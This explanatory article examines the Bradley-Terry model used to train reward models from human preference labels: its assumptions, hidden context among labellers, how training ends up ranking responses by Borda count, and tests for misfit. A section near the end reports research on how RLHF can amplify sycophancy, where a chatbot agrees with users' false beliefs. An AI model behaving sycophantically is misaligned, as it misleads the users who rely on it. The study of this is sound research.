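# Limits of the Bradley-Terry model for human preference labels on ambiguous or heavy-tailed content

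## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about people who label responses?

The Bradley-Terry (BT) model assigns a score to each of two things being compared, and the chance that one beats the other depends only on the difference between their scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out in the 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists college sports, wine tasting, journal citations and animal behaviour among its later uses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, adopted it to turn people's choices between two answers into a number that a training algorithm can maximise.

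A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person (the labeller) preferred. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. They then train the policy, the language model that users will interact with, to write responses that score highly.

Much later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses give 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer that output a single number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to raise that number minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's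 output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The penalty matters because a reward model's scores are only trustworthy on text that resembles its training data.

### The formula and the loss

Take a prompt x and two responses, a and b, with scores r(x, a) and r(x, b). Under the BT model,

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the reward gap. The curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability is the link function, and in the BT model that curve is σ. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks a. Adding ten points to every response changes nothing, since only gaps enter the formula; OpenAI's team used this freedom to shift the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

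Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)),

averaged over the dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred response two points ahead pays 0.13 on that label. One that puts it two points behind pays 2.13. If many labellers judged the same pair and a share p of them chose a, the average loss on that pair would be lowest at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)), which is the gap at which the formula reproduces p exactly.

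Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but keeps the BT assumption about labellers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each response its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant for the prompt, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranged, this means the reward of a response equals β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The BT formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss on the policy itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of such methods,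 classes both DPO and the reward model it replaces as BT methods, along with a later variant called SimPO. Its table also includes methods with other foundations, such as KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" mark on a single response.

### Why anyone would expect people to choose this way

The usual justification for assuming that a labeller's choices follow a logistic curve goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare things through noisy impressions. In each comparison, each thing produces an impression equal to its true strength plus an error, and the person picks the thing that makes the stronger impression. The formula for the choice probabilities depends on the distribution of the errors.

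Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write r_a and r_b for the two true scores. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The chance that b's impression falls below some level t is exp(−e^(r_b) e^(−t)).
2. The density of a's impression at exactly t is e^(r_a) e^(−t) exp(−e^(r_a) e^(−t)).
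3. Response a wins if its impression lands at t and b's lands lower. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every t gives e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)).

That is the BT formula. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale follows a logistic distribution, and σ is its cumulative distribution function.

Thurstone himself took the errors to be Gaussian. The same reasoning then gives the cumulative normal curve as the link function, and the result is called the Thurstone or Thurstone-Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for how each model could arise if an impression sums up many small stimuli. If a person averages the stimuli, the errors are Gaussian, but if the strongest stimulus decides, extreme-value theory leads to the BT model, usually by way of the Gumbel distribution. Nobody has much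 idea which of these a labeller does when reading two chatbot answers, but for most pairs it hardly matters, because the two fitted models are usually very similar. The table compares them, with the Gaussian curve rescaled to agree with BT at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Odds under BT | Chance of preferring the higher-scored response, BT | Same, Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
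| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

BT and the Gaussian version diverge when one response scores much higher than the other. At a gap of 5, BT predicts that a labeler will pick the lower-scored response in about one comparison in 150, while the Gaussian version predicts about one in 1,000. Errors with heavier tails than either model assumes would make such choices even more common.

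The BT model is compatible with some heavy-tailed noise. Thompson and Singh also derived it from Fréchet-distributed impressions, which are heavy-tailed. This works because the logarithm of a Fréchet variable is a Gumbel variable, and taking logarithms of both impressions never changes which one is larger. In that version, quality multiplies the noise instead of adding to it. The model's assumption about noise therefore applies on a scale where quality and noise add.

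### Three assumptions about labellers

Thurstone's story concerns one person whose impressions fluctuate. Preference data for language models come from many people, and usually each of them judges a given pair once at most. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, pointed out that the early papers on training from human preferences never spelled out what the BT model then requires. They filled the gap with three assumptions:

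- Every response to a prompt has a true score, and that score is a fixed number.
- A given labeller's choice is deterministic. The labeller adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and picks the higher total.
- The difference between a labeller's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, drawn independently and from the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses.

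Under these assumptions, the randomness comes from which labeller gets the pair, and the same labeller would give the same answer twice. Sun and colleagues note that fixed scores and random outcomes give the same formula, and with one label per pair no dataset could distinguish the two accounts. Asking the same labeller again helps if their choice is a noisy reading of the true score, but adds nothing if it reflects a stable conviction.

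The third assumption, independence, matters most and is the hardest to believe. It means that a labeller's bias on one pair doesn't help predict their bias on the next. But a labeller who dislikes being lectured will mark down preachy answers on prompt after prompt, and one who reads quickly will keep favouring short answers. These biases are examples of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input.

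An average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. OpenAI found that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If agreement means that two labellers pick the same response, that rate could arise in very different ways. If every pair had the same reward gap, the gap would be about 1.65 and 84% of labellers would choose the better response each time, which would look like mild noise around a shared standard. But the rate would also be 73% if labellers were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, leaving more than half the pairs without a majority preference.

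### Odds that multiply along a chain

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a fixed score, so the preference rates for a over b and b over c determine the rate for a over c. If the log odds of a over b are r_a − r_b, and those of b over c are r_b − r_c, then the log odds of a over c must be their sum, r_a − r_c. The odds therefore multiply. If labellers prefer a to b 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and prefer b to c 80% of the time as well, the odds of a over c must be 16 to 1, or 94%. If they also prefer c to a fourth response d 80% of the time, the odds of a over d must be 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

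This rule is much stronger than ordinary consistency. Someone who thinks a is better than b and b is better than c, and so a is better than c, is rational and may still choose a over c only 85% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the BT formula follows if odds multiply along every chain, so the rule and the model are equivalent. Luce and Suppes state the rule in terms of cycles, requiring the chance of seeing a beat b, b beat c and c beat a to equal the chance of seeing all three results reversed. Such rules can be tested on real labels, and Raheja and Pochhi list cyclic preferences among the known violations.

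The classical way of fitting the model also loses information about cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. When each item has its own free score, the fitted scores depend on the results only through each item's total number of wins. Reversing all three results in a cycle leaves those totals unchanged, so the fitted scores stay the same.

This simplicity is also the model's best statistical defence. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1980s result, by Henery and by Joe, that among all tables of choice probabilities in which every item's expected wins match its observed wins, the BT table has the highest entropy. Roughly, this means that it adds the least to what the data already contain. BT is therefore a sensible default for somebody who knows only the win totals, but the defence is weaker for somebody who knows more, for instance that the labellers fall into two camps.

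### What the formula leaves no room for

Most of the later trouble with ambiguous or controversial content starts from four commitments that are already in the formula.

The BT model gives responses a and b to a prompt x one score each, r(x, a) and r(x, b), and assumes these scores are the same for everyone who labels them. If nurses prefer the clinical answer to a question about medicines and teenagers prefer the gentle one, the model can't represent that difference.

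The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labellers' judgments are equally noisy on every prompt. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a large difference in quality judged sloppily from a small difference judged with care, so the model cannot separate the size of the noise from the scale of the scores. This is harmless if the size is constant. But suppose labellers are twice as noisy about poems as about arithmetic. A difference in quality that produces a score gap of 2 and 88% agreement with the better answer on an arithmetic prompt will produce only 73% agreement on a poem, and the reward model will learn a gap of 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward need only rank responses correctly to be useful in later training, a property they call order consistency. On that view, the smaller gap does less damage than it might seem to.

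The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labellers never declare a tie. Its two probabilities add up to one, so a labeller who finds both responses equally good, or equally awful, must still pick a winner. DPO in its original form makes the same assumption, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modifies it to allow ties. Sometimes hard cases are removed during data collection. OpenAI, for example, told its labellers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This makes the data cleaner, but it also keeps some of the ambiguity from reaching the reward model.

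The Bradley-Terry model treats two responses as equally good when labellers split evenly between them. Labellers might split 50–50 between two tomato soup recipes that differ by a pinch of salt because they have no real preference. When the question is which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, they might also split 50–50 between a full answer and a refusal because half strongly prefer the answer and half strongly prefer the refusal. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero in both cases, although a developer would surely want to treat indifference and deep disagreement differently.

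OpenAI's team acknowledged in a 2022 paper that most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. They wrote that several labels per example would have shown where labellers disagree, and that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target in those cases, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group.

### One vote per pair

The BT model has a good record in rating chess players and sports teams and in ranking chatbots. Sun and colleagues explain why this record alone doesn't show that the model will work well for reward modeling.

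Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. The data that Sun and colleagues cite contain more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In theory, estimating scores for N chatbots requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, which is somewhere in the hundreds for 130 chatbots. The arena has thousands of times that many, and anyone can check the Bradley-Terry model's predictions against the recorded win rates for pairs of chatbots that were compared often.

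In reward modelling, the players are the responses. A typical dataset with N responses has N/2 comparisons because each response is compared only once. That is far below the theoretical minimum, and no method could estimate a separate score for each response from it. The reward model also has to score responses generated after the labelling.

The procedure can still work with sparse data because it uses regression, which makes the score a function of the response's features instead of a free number for each response. Statisticians have used this approach since the 1970s to rate teams that have played few matches, with features such as the composition of the squad. In a reward model, the features are the language model's internal representation of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough labels, and a true reward function that varies smoothly with those features, a neural network's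 predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones. The proof addresses the worry about sparse data, but it assumes that a single true reward function exists.

A single label shows which response won but not how contested the choice was. In Bradley-Terry regression, the network can learn that one kind of pair divides people 60–40 and another 95–5 only by pooling labels from pairs that it represents as similar. Any split it estimates this way mixes variation between labellers with variation between pairs.

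InstructGPT-style rankings reduce this contrast only slightly. When a labeler ranks nine responses to a prompt, each response is compared with eight others, but all eight results come from one person in one sitting. The results also can't contain cycles, because they come from a ranked list. OpenAI's team found these comparisons so correlated that shuffling them into the dataset as separate items made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the team kept all the pairs from a prompt together.

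### How far the model is still in use

BT training is still the standard method. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) introduces it as the common way to model preferences, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) says alignment typically relies on a reward model trained on BT-style pairs. Both papers then propose approaches that go beyond it.

One alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the responses before it grades them. Another is the rubric, an explicit list of criteria that a judging model uses to check a response. Releases from the chipmaker NVIDIA show a shift towards generative reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reward model on human preference pairs with the BT loss, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a generative reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025),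 citing several other papers, explains that generative reward models generalise better than traditional BT models, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit their errors.

The benchmark evidence is more mixed. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), models that output a single score dominate RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models, though their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) likewise finds that single-score models do best overall, but generative ones do better on mathematical reasoning. Model size also seems to matter. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-score models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. These comparisons group models by output, not training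 method, so they are only indirect evidence about the BT loss. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that judge images as well as text, stresses that the older design, a plain scoring model, runs much faster than one that must first write a critique.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, goes furthest and calls single-number rewards structurally inadequate. But replacing the Bradley-Terry loss does not necessarily remove its assumptions. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares two responses, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and rates the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, which has no midpoint for "equally good". When the helpfulness scores tie, the training code uses the pair's rating to break the tie. It then averages each response's results across its comparisons, adjusts for length, and gives the policy one number per response.

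## What does a reward model learn when labels break the assumptions?

Bradley-Terry training gives every response a score, even when no set of scores could reproduce the labellers' choices. In that case the model is misspecified, and the scores are a compromise that minimises the average log loss over the pairs that labellers compared. If they compared every pair equally often, the scores rank responses by their average chance of winning.

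### The closest fit

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, let p be the share of labellers who would choose a, and let q be the share that the BT model predicts from the reward gap. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that with unlimited labels the BT loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average, over pairs, of

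KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that the KL penalty uses. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ more. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. So training picks the table of choice probabilities with the smallest average divergence from the true table, among those the BT model can produce.

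Under this measure, the penalty for predicting an even split is 0.02 on a pair that really divides labellers 60–40 and 0.60, about thirty times as large, on a pair that divides them 98–2. Near-unanimous pairs therefore influence the scores most. Pairs that nobody compared have no weight, so the reward model's predictions for them depend entirely on what it learned from other pairs.

The constant in the theorem reflects how much labellers disagree, and no reward model can reduce it. Even a perfect prediction on a 60–40 pair leaves a loss of 0.67. With one label per pair, a developer doesn't know the constant, and so can't tell whether a high training loss comes from ordinary disagreement that the BT model describes correctly or from choices that it can't describe.

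### When an exact fit exists

Pukdee and colleagues also give the condition under which the compromise disappears. Count how often a beats b in the dataset and divide by how often b beats a. The BT model can match the true choice probabilities if and only if, for each prompt, every response has some positive number h such that

(frequency of a beating b) / (frequency of b beating a) = h(a) / h(b)

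for every pair that labellers compared. The score is then log h, and training with unlimited labels recovers the true choice probabilities on those pairs. The requirement on h is the rule that odds multiply along a chain, restated for a dataset. How often labellers saw each pair doesn't matter here, because it cancels in the ratio.

The condition is hard to check directly, but one way of building a dataset guarantees it. Suppose that for each prompt the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response independently from another, p₋. The ratio above becomes p₊(a)p₋(b) / [p₊(b)p₋(a)], which has the required form with h = p₊/p₋. The fitted score is the logarithm of how many times more common a response is among winners than among losers. A response that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1.

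In human preference labels, the winning response is rarely independent of the losing one. A labeller sees both responses before choosing, so a mediocre response wins mostly when the other is poor. This happens even when labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so dependence between winners and losers isn't evidence against the model.

Independence is realistic when a developer makes synthetic pairs, taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The BT fit is then exact, but the score only measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. A BT model can therefore fit a dataset exactly even when the dataset contains no human judgement.

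Even when an exact fit exists, finding it takes enough comparisons of the right kind. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on synthetic comparisons among 16 items whose true scores they knew. They varied how the losing items were drawn, from mostly low-scoring ones to mostly high-scoring ones. At either extreme, the comparisons linked the items poorly and the learned rankings were less accurate. Better links didn't help, though, where the true scores were very close together. The labels came from a BT model, so the errors reflect a shortage of information, not misspecification.

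### Hidden context

The theorem about the closest fit applies whatever the reason for the misfit, but saying more about the result requires an account of where the labels come from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general one based on hidden context, the information that affects a label but never reaches the reward model. The utility of response a in hidden context z is u(a, z). A labeller in context z picks the response with the higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The share of labellers who prefer a to b is then the share of contexts in which a has the higher utility, plus half the share in which the two tie.

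A labeller's identity is the obvious example of hidden context, since developers usually pool everyone's labels anonymously. The date is another, if people judge differently at different times of year and the reward model's input doesn't include it. The labeller's task can also be hidden. For some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judged which response was more helpful, and for others, which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both isn't given the question that each label answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues even include passing errors of judgement, by letting z stand for random noise on each response.

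By that definition, nearly every preference dataset has hidden context, but some of it is harmless. If z is only independent Gumbel noise with the same scale for every response, the BT model is exactly right. Problems arise when the context has structure, for example when the labellers who like one response are the ones who dislike another.

### From the loss to the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses. It is named after a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that BT training on evenly sampled pairs ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. Rajkumar and Agarwal found similar links between BT and Borda count in 2014, without considering hidden context.

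The proof requires only the derivative of the loss. It assumes n responses to one prompt, with every pair compared equally often. Here p(a, c) is the share of labellers who prefer a to c.

1. The expected loss on the pair a and c is −p(a, c) log σ(r_a − r_c) − (1 − p(a, c)) log σ(r_c − r_a). Its derivative with respect to r_a is σ(r_a − r_c) − p(a, c), the predicted chance that a wins minus the true chance.
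2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all of a's rivals. So the sum of σ(r_a − r_c) over the rivals equals the sum of p(a, c) over the rivals.
3. The sum of the true chances is n − 1 times a's Borda count. The model therefore gets every response's total wins right, although it may get every single pair wrong.
4. Suppose r_a is greater than r_b. Then a has a higher predicted chance than b against each rival they share, and a better than even chance against b itself. So a has the higher predicted total, and by step 3 the higher Borda count. If the two scores are equal, so are the totals.

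The matching totals in step 2 depend on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's Gaussian curve, the derivative weights each pair's error by an amount that depends on the predicted probability, so the totals need not match. Step 4 works for any strictly increasing link function. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes this and studies a version of the model whose link function may have flat stretches, so a higher score no longer guarantees a higher total.

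If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which keeps the scores finite and preserves the Borda ranking.

### Three responses and two camps

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, but a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks b first because b's unanimous win over c outweighs its loss to a. The Borda counts (average win rates) are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. With a's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c.

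| Pair | Labellers who prefer the first response | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The model gives the wrong probability for all three pairs, and for a against b it favours the wrong item. The win totals still match, with a winning 1.2 of its two comparisons in both columns and b winning 1.4. The model's preference between a and b improves the fit only slightly, since the three KL divergences add up to 0.333 at the best fit and 0.348 at the best fit that ties a with b.

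Removing c leaves only the 60–40 split between a and b, so a wins by a gap of 0.41, even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b. Response a also comes out on top if c stays but labellers compare a with b more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, because the closest fit gives more weight to common pairs. Adding a fourth response that everyone ranks just below a has the same effect. Both camps prefer a to the new response, which raises a's Borda count to 0.73, against 0.60 for b.

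The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the developer chose to compare. These usually come from a language model. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the same model, the derivation still holds, with each rival weighted by how often the model generates it. A response's rank then depends on its win rate against that model's typical output, so generating the responses with a different model can change the ranking even if the labellers stay the same.

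The theorem applies to an ideal case with unlimited labels, where each response's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model has to give similar scores to responses it represents as similar, so its ranking only approximates a Borda ranking.

Borda's rule can also reward lying, a weakness that voting theorists know well. In the example, the 60% camp can move its favourite response to the top by pretending to prefer c to b. If a bit more than a third of the camp does this, b's Borda count drops below 0.6 and a wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers who want to influence a chatbot have the same incentive. A developer could avoid the Borda count by estimating the choice probability for every pair and then applying another voting rule. Counting majority wins would choose a here, although majorities can form cycles.

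### What responses are worth, and how often they win

A natural alternative to the Borda count is expected utility, the average of u(a, z) over the hidden contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression would recover expected utility if labellers could report utilities as numbers. They also prove that the Borda count equals the average, over the same contexts, of the percentile of a response's utility among all the responses. A response that somebody finds slightly better than the alternatives can therefore sit at the hundredth percentile, just like one that changes their life.

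The two rankings agree if the variation in utility due to hidden context is independent across responses, has the same distribution for each, and meets a mild technical condition that normal and uniform noise both satisfy. The noise need not be Gumbel, so BT training can get the order right even when its choice probabilities are wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that this order consistency is enough for later training.

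The agreement breaks down when people disagree more about some responses than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and 20 for the other 20%. Including it has an expected utility of 3.2, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that includes it, so the reward model learns to score the answer without it higher.

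A majority outvoting a minority is only part of the explanation. In another example from the same paper, response a has utility 10 for 60% of labellers and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, respectively. In every pair, most labellers prefer the response with the higher expected utility, but BT training still ranks b first because its Borda count is 0.65 and a's is 0.60.

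The same paper also includes a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Each response's utility equals its number, except that responses from 0.8 upwards are worth double their number in half the contexts and nothing in the other half. Expected utility still rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda count doesn't, because the top fifth of responses lose to all the others in half the contexts. By the percentile identity, the response numbered 1 has the same Borda count as the one numbered 0.45. The model's learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

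No method of training on comparisons alone can fix this in general. Suppose a is worth 0 to everybody, and b is worth 3 to half of labellers and −1 to the other half. Then b is better on average. If b is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the others, a is better on average. Labellers split 50–50 in both cases, so no algorithm given only their choices can tell the cases apart. A model that outputs a spread of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, can flag such disagreement, but it can't recover how strongly labellers feel, because the labels don't record that.

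Expected utility may not be what a developer should want. Using it means deciding that one person's utility of 20 outweighs several other people's −1, and it gives the most influence to the people who care most. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Their theorem shows that a developer who uses BT training is choosing one way of combining people's preferences over another, possibly without noticing.

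### A best fit with the opposite sign

Misspecification can also mislead someone who checks the labels for bias before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a learned reward, makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. For a prompt that contains such a belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For every pair with one response of each type, they convert the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing response into log odds. They then average the log odds over the pairs, weighting each pair by how often the starting model would write the two responses.

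If the BT model holds, each pair's log odds equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. The average log odds across pairs therefore equal the mean score of agreeing responses minus the mean score of correcting ones, and a positive value means agreeing responses score higher on average. A win rate would be a less reliable guide to mean scores. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score 1 and 10% score −12. The agreeing responses win about 66% of the comparisons, but their mean score is −0.3.

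When the BT model does not hold, the log-odds measure can fail too. Shapira and colleagues constructed a prompt with four possible responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, and the starting model writes them 10% and 50% of the time. Responses c and d correct the user, and it writes them 30% and 10% of the time.

| Pair | Weight in the average | Labellers who prefer the agreeing response | Log odds | BT prediction |
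|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | +3.89 | 58% |

The best BT fit scores agreeing responses 0.066 below correcting ones on average, even though the average log odds of +0.316 suggest that the learned reward will favour agreement. The fitted scores are about −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d.

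The positive average comes entirely from b's 98% win rate against d. BT training can't reproduce that rate because labellers also prefer d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, so the three majority preferences form a cycle. The trained model predicts a 58% win rate for b against d, and most of the apparent bias towards agreement disappears.

The correcting response wins three of the four match-ups, and agreeing responses win only 48.4% of comparisons on average, weighted as in the table. By that count the fitted reward has the right sign, unlike the log odds, so it would be too strong to say that the fit overturns what labellers want. The example does show that "labellers lean towards agreement" has no single meaning once the BT model fails, and that an audit of the labels can predict the wrong direction for the reward.

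Shapira and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for the misspecified case. The reward will favour agreement if the average log odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the model's average error in predicting these pairs, and δ is set so that every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. The guarantee is useful when the model fits well and no pair is close to unanimous. In the four-response case, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the average log odds would have to exceed roughly 9. Even if 98% of labellers favoured agreement on every pair, the average would be only 3.9.

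## How can one tell whether real labels follow the model?

Testing the BT model requires several labels on the same pair and at least three responses to one prompt, with every pair among them compared. Most preference datasets have neither. Unless a dataset has both, almost any set of labels is compatible with some set of scores.

### Why a single pair proves nothing

BT can exactly fit any share of labellers who prefer a to b, short of unanimity, by setting the reward gap between them. Adding a third response c that is compared only with b doesn't test the model, because c's reward can be set to fit that share too. BT makes a prediction only once labellers also compare a with c, since the other two gaps already determine that one. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n responses but only n − 1 free gaps, so the model must predict the remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 shares without any further adjustment,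 which is one share for three responses and 28 for nine.

One label on each side of the triangle isn't enough either. Suppose the labels form a cycle: a over b, b over c and c over a. If the three scores are equal, each label is a coin toss and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so labels that follow BT perfectly form a cycle 25% of the time. If the labels are independent, no set of BT scores produces cycles more often than that, so a developer with a great many such triangles could refute the model by finding cycles in clearly more than a quarter of them. But the test is weak, because unequal scores push the expected rate well below 25%, and labels can violate the model without producing cycles more than 25% of the time.

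Even a large dataset can't show whether preferences are cyclic if its labels come from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, more than four pairs per question. Nearly all of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. Comparing scores can't produce a cycle, so these labels would contain none even if the voters' preferences were cyclic. Ranked lists like OpenAI's for InstructGPT can't reveal cycles either.

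A dataset of jokes that Edwin Simpson and colleagues built in 2019 comes closer to what is needed for a test. Each of its 4,030 jokes appears in 14 pairs, and five people judged each pair. But for an evenly split pair, the preference rate estimated from five labels has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points would take a hundred labels.

### What to test

The most direct test is to predict one pair from two others, using the rule that odds multiply along a chain. If 70% of labellers prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, BT predicts that 84% will prefer a to c. Suppose 400 labellers judge each pair and only 70% choose a over c. Sampling error could explain a gap of a few points, but not 14. Thurstone's Gaussian curve predicts 85%, so it fails too.

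Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition. It requires that if at least half of labellers prefer a to b and at least half prefer b to c, then the share who prefer a to c is at least as large as either of those shares. Every model with one fixed score per response and one increasing link function meets this condition, because the score gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c, and neither is negative. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing function therefore can't fix a violation.

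Responses with fixed scores can still violate strong stochastic transitivity if some attract noisier judgements than others. Suppose labellers' impressions are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 1 for a, 0 for b and −0.5 for c. Response c is controversial, so impressions of it have a standard deviation of 3, against 0.5 for the other two. Then 92% of labellers prefer a to b and 57% prefer b to c, but only 69% prefer a to c. Majority preferences still rank a above b above c, but strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92% to prefer a to c.

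Estimated shares also break the rule by luck, so a test needs a null model, a simulation of how many violations noise alone would produce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, built one in four steps:

1. Put the items in order of Borda count. For every three items, measure how far the share for the first over the third falls short of the larger of the other two shares, counting zero if it doesn't. Average these shortfalls.
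2. Fit the best increasing curve from the gap in Borda count to the win rate. The curve describes a world in which a single ordering explains every choice.
3. Simulate the original number of choices from that curve 1,000 times, and recompute the average shortfall each time.
4. Reject the single ordering if the real shortfall is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

In the second step, a gap in Borda count approximates a gap in score only when the scores are close together, so a rejection doesn't quite rule out every model with one score per item.

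Counting three-way cycles is a simpler test, but its interpretation also depends on the null model. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight language models choose between pairs drawn from 200 films, with 20,000 comparisons per model. Majority choices formed cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of film triads. Coin tosses would give 25%, and simulated choices from each model's own fitted BT scores gave 16.1% to 19.9%, so the real choices contained fewer cycles than BT predicts. This is probably because the models answered at their least random setting and gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 96% of the time, whereas BT treats a choice between closely scored films as nearly a coin toss. Jee and Shaw conclude that BT is a conservative approximation. That is fair if the goal is to rank films, but if the goal is to estimate choice probabilities,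 too few cycles is also a sign of poor fit.

Developers can also hold out some pairs, fit the model to the rest and check the predicted win rates. Among held-out pairs where BT predicts 80%, labellers should choose the higher-scored response about 80% of the time. This calibration check works on ordinary data with one label per pair because it pools pairs with similar predictions, but errors in opposite directions cancel out within a pool. If the check fails, the network may only need better training. Predicting only which response wins is easier. Jee and Shaw's fitted scores picked the winner in 69% to 83% of held-out comparisons, but this is little evidence that the predicted win rates were accurate.

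### Three consistent labellers and a cycle

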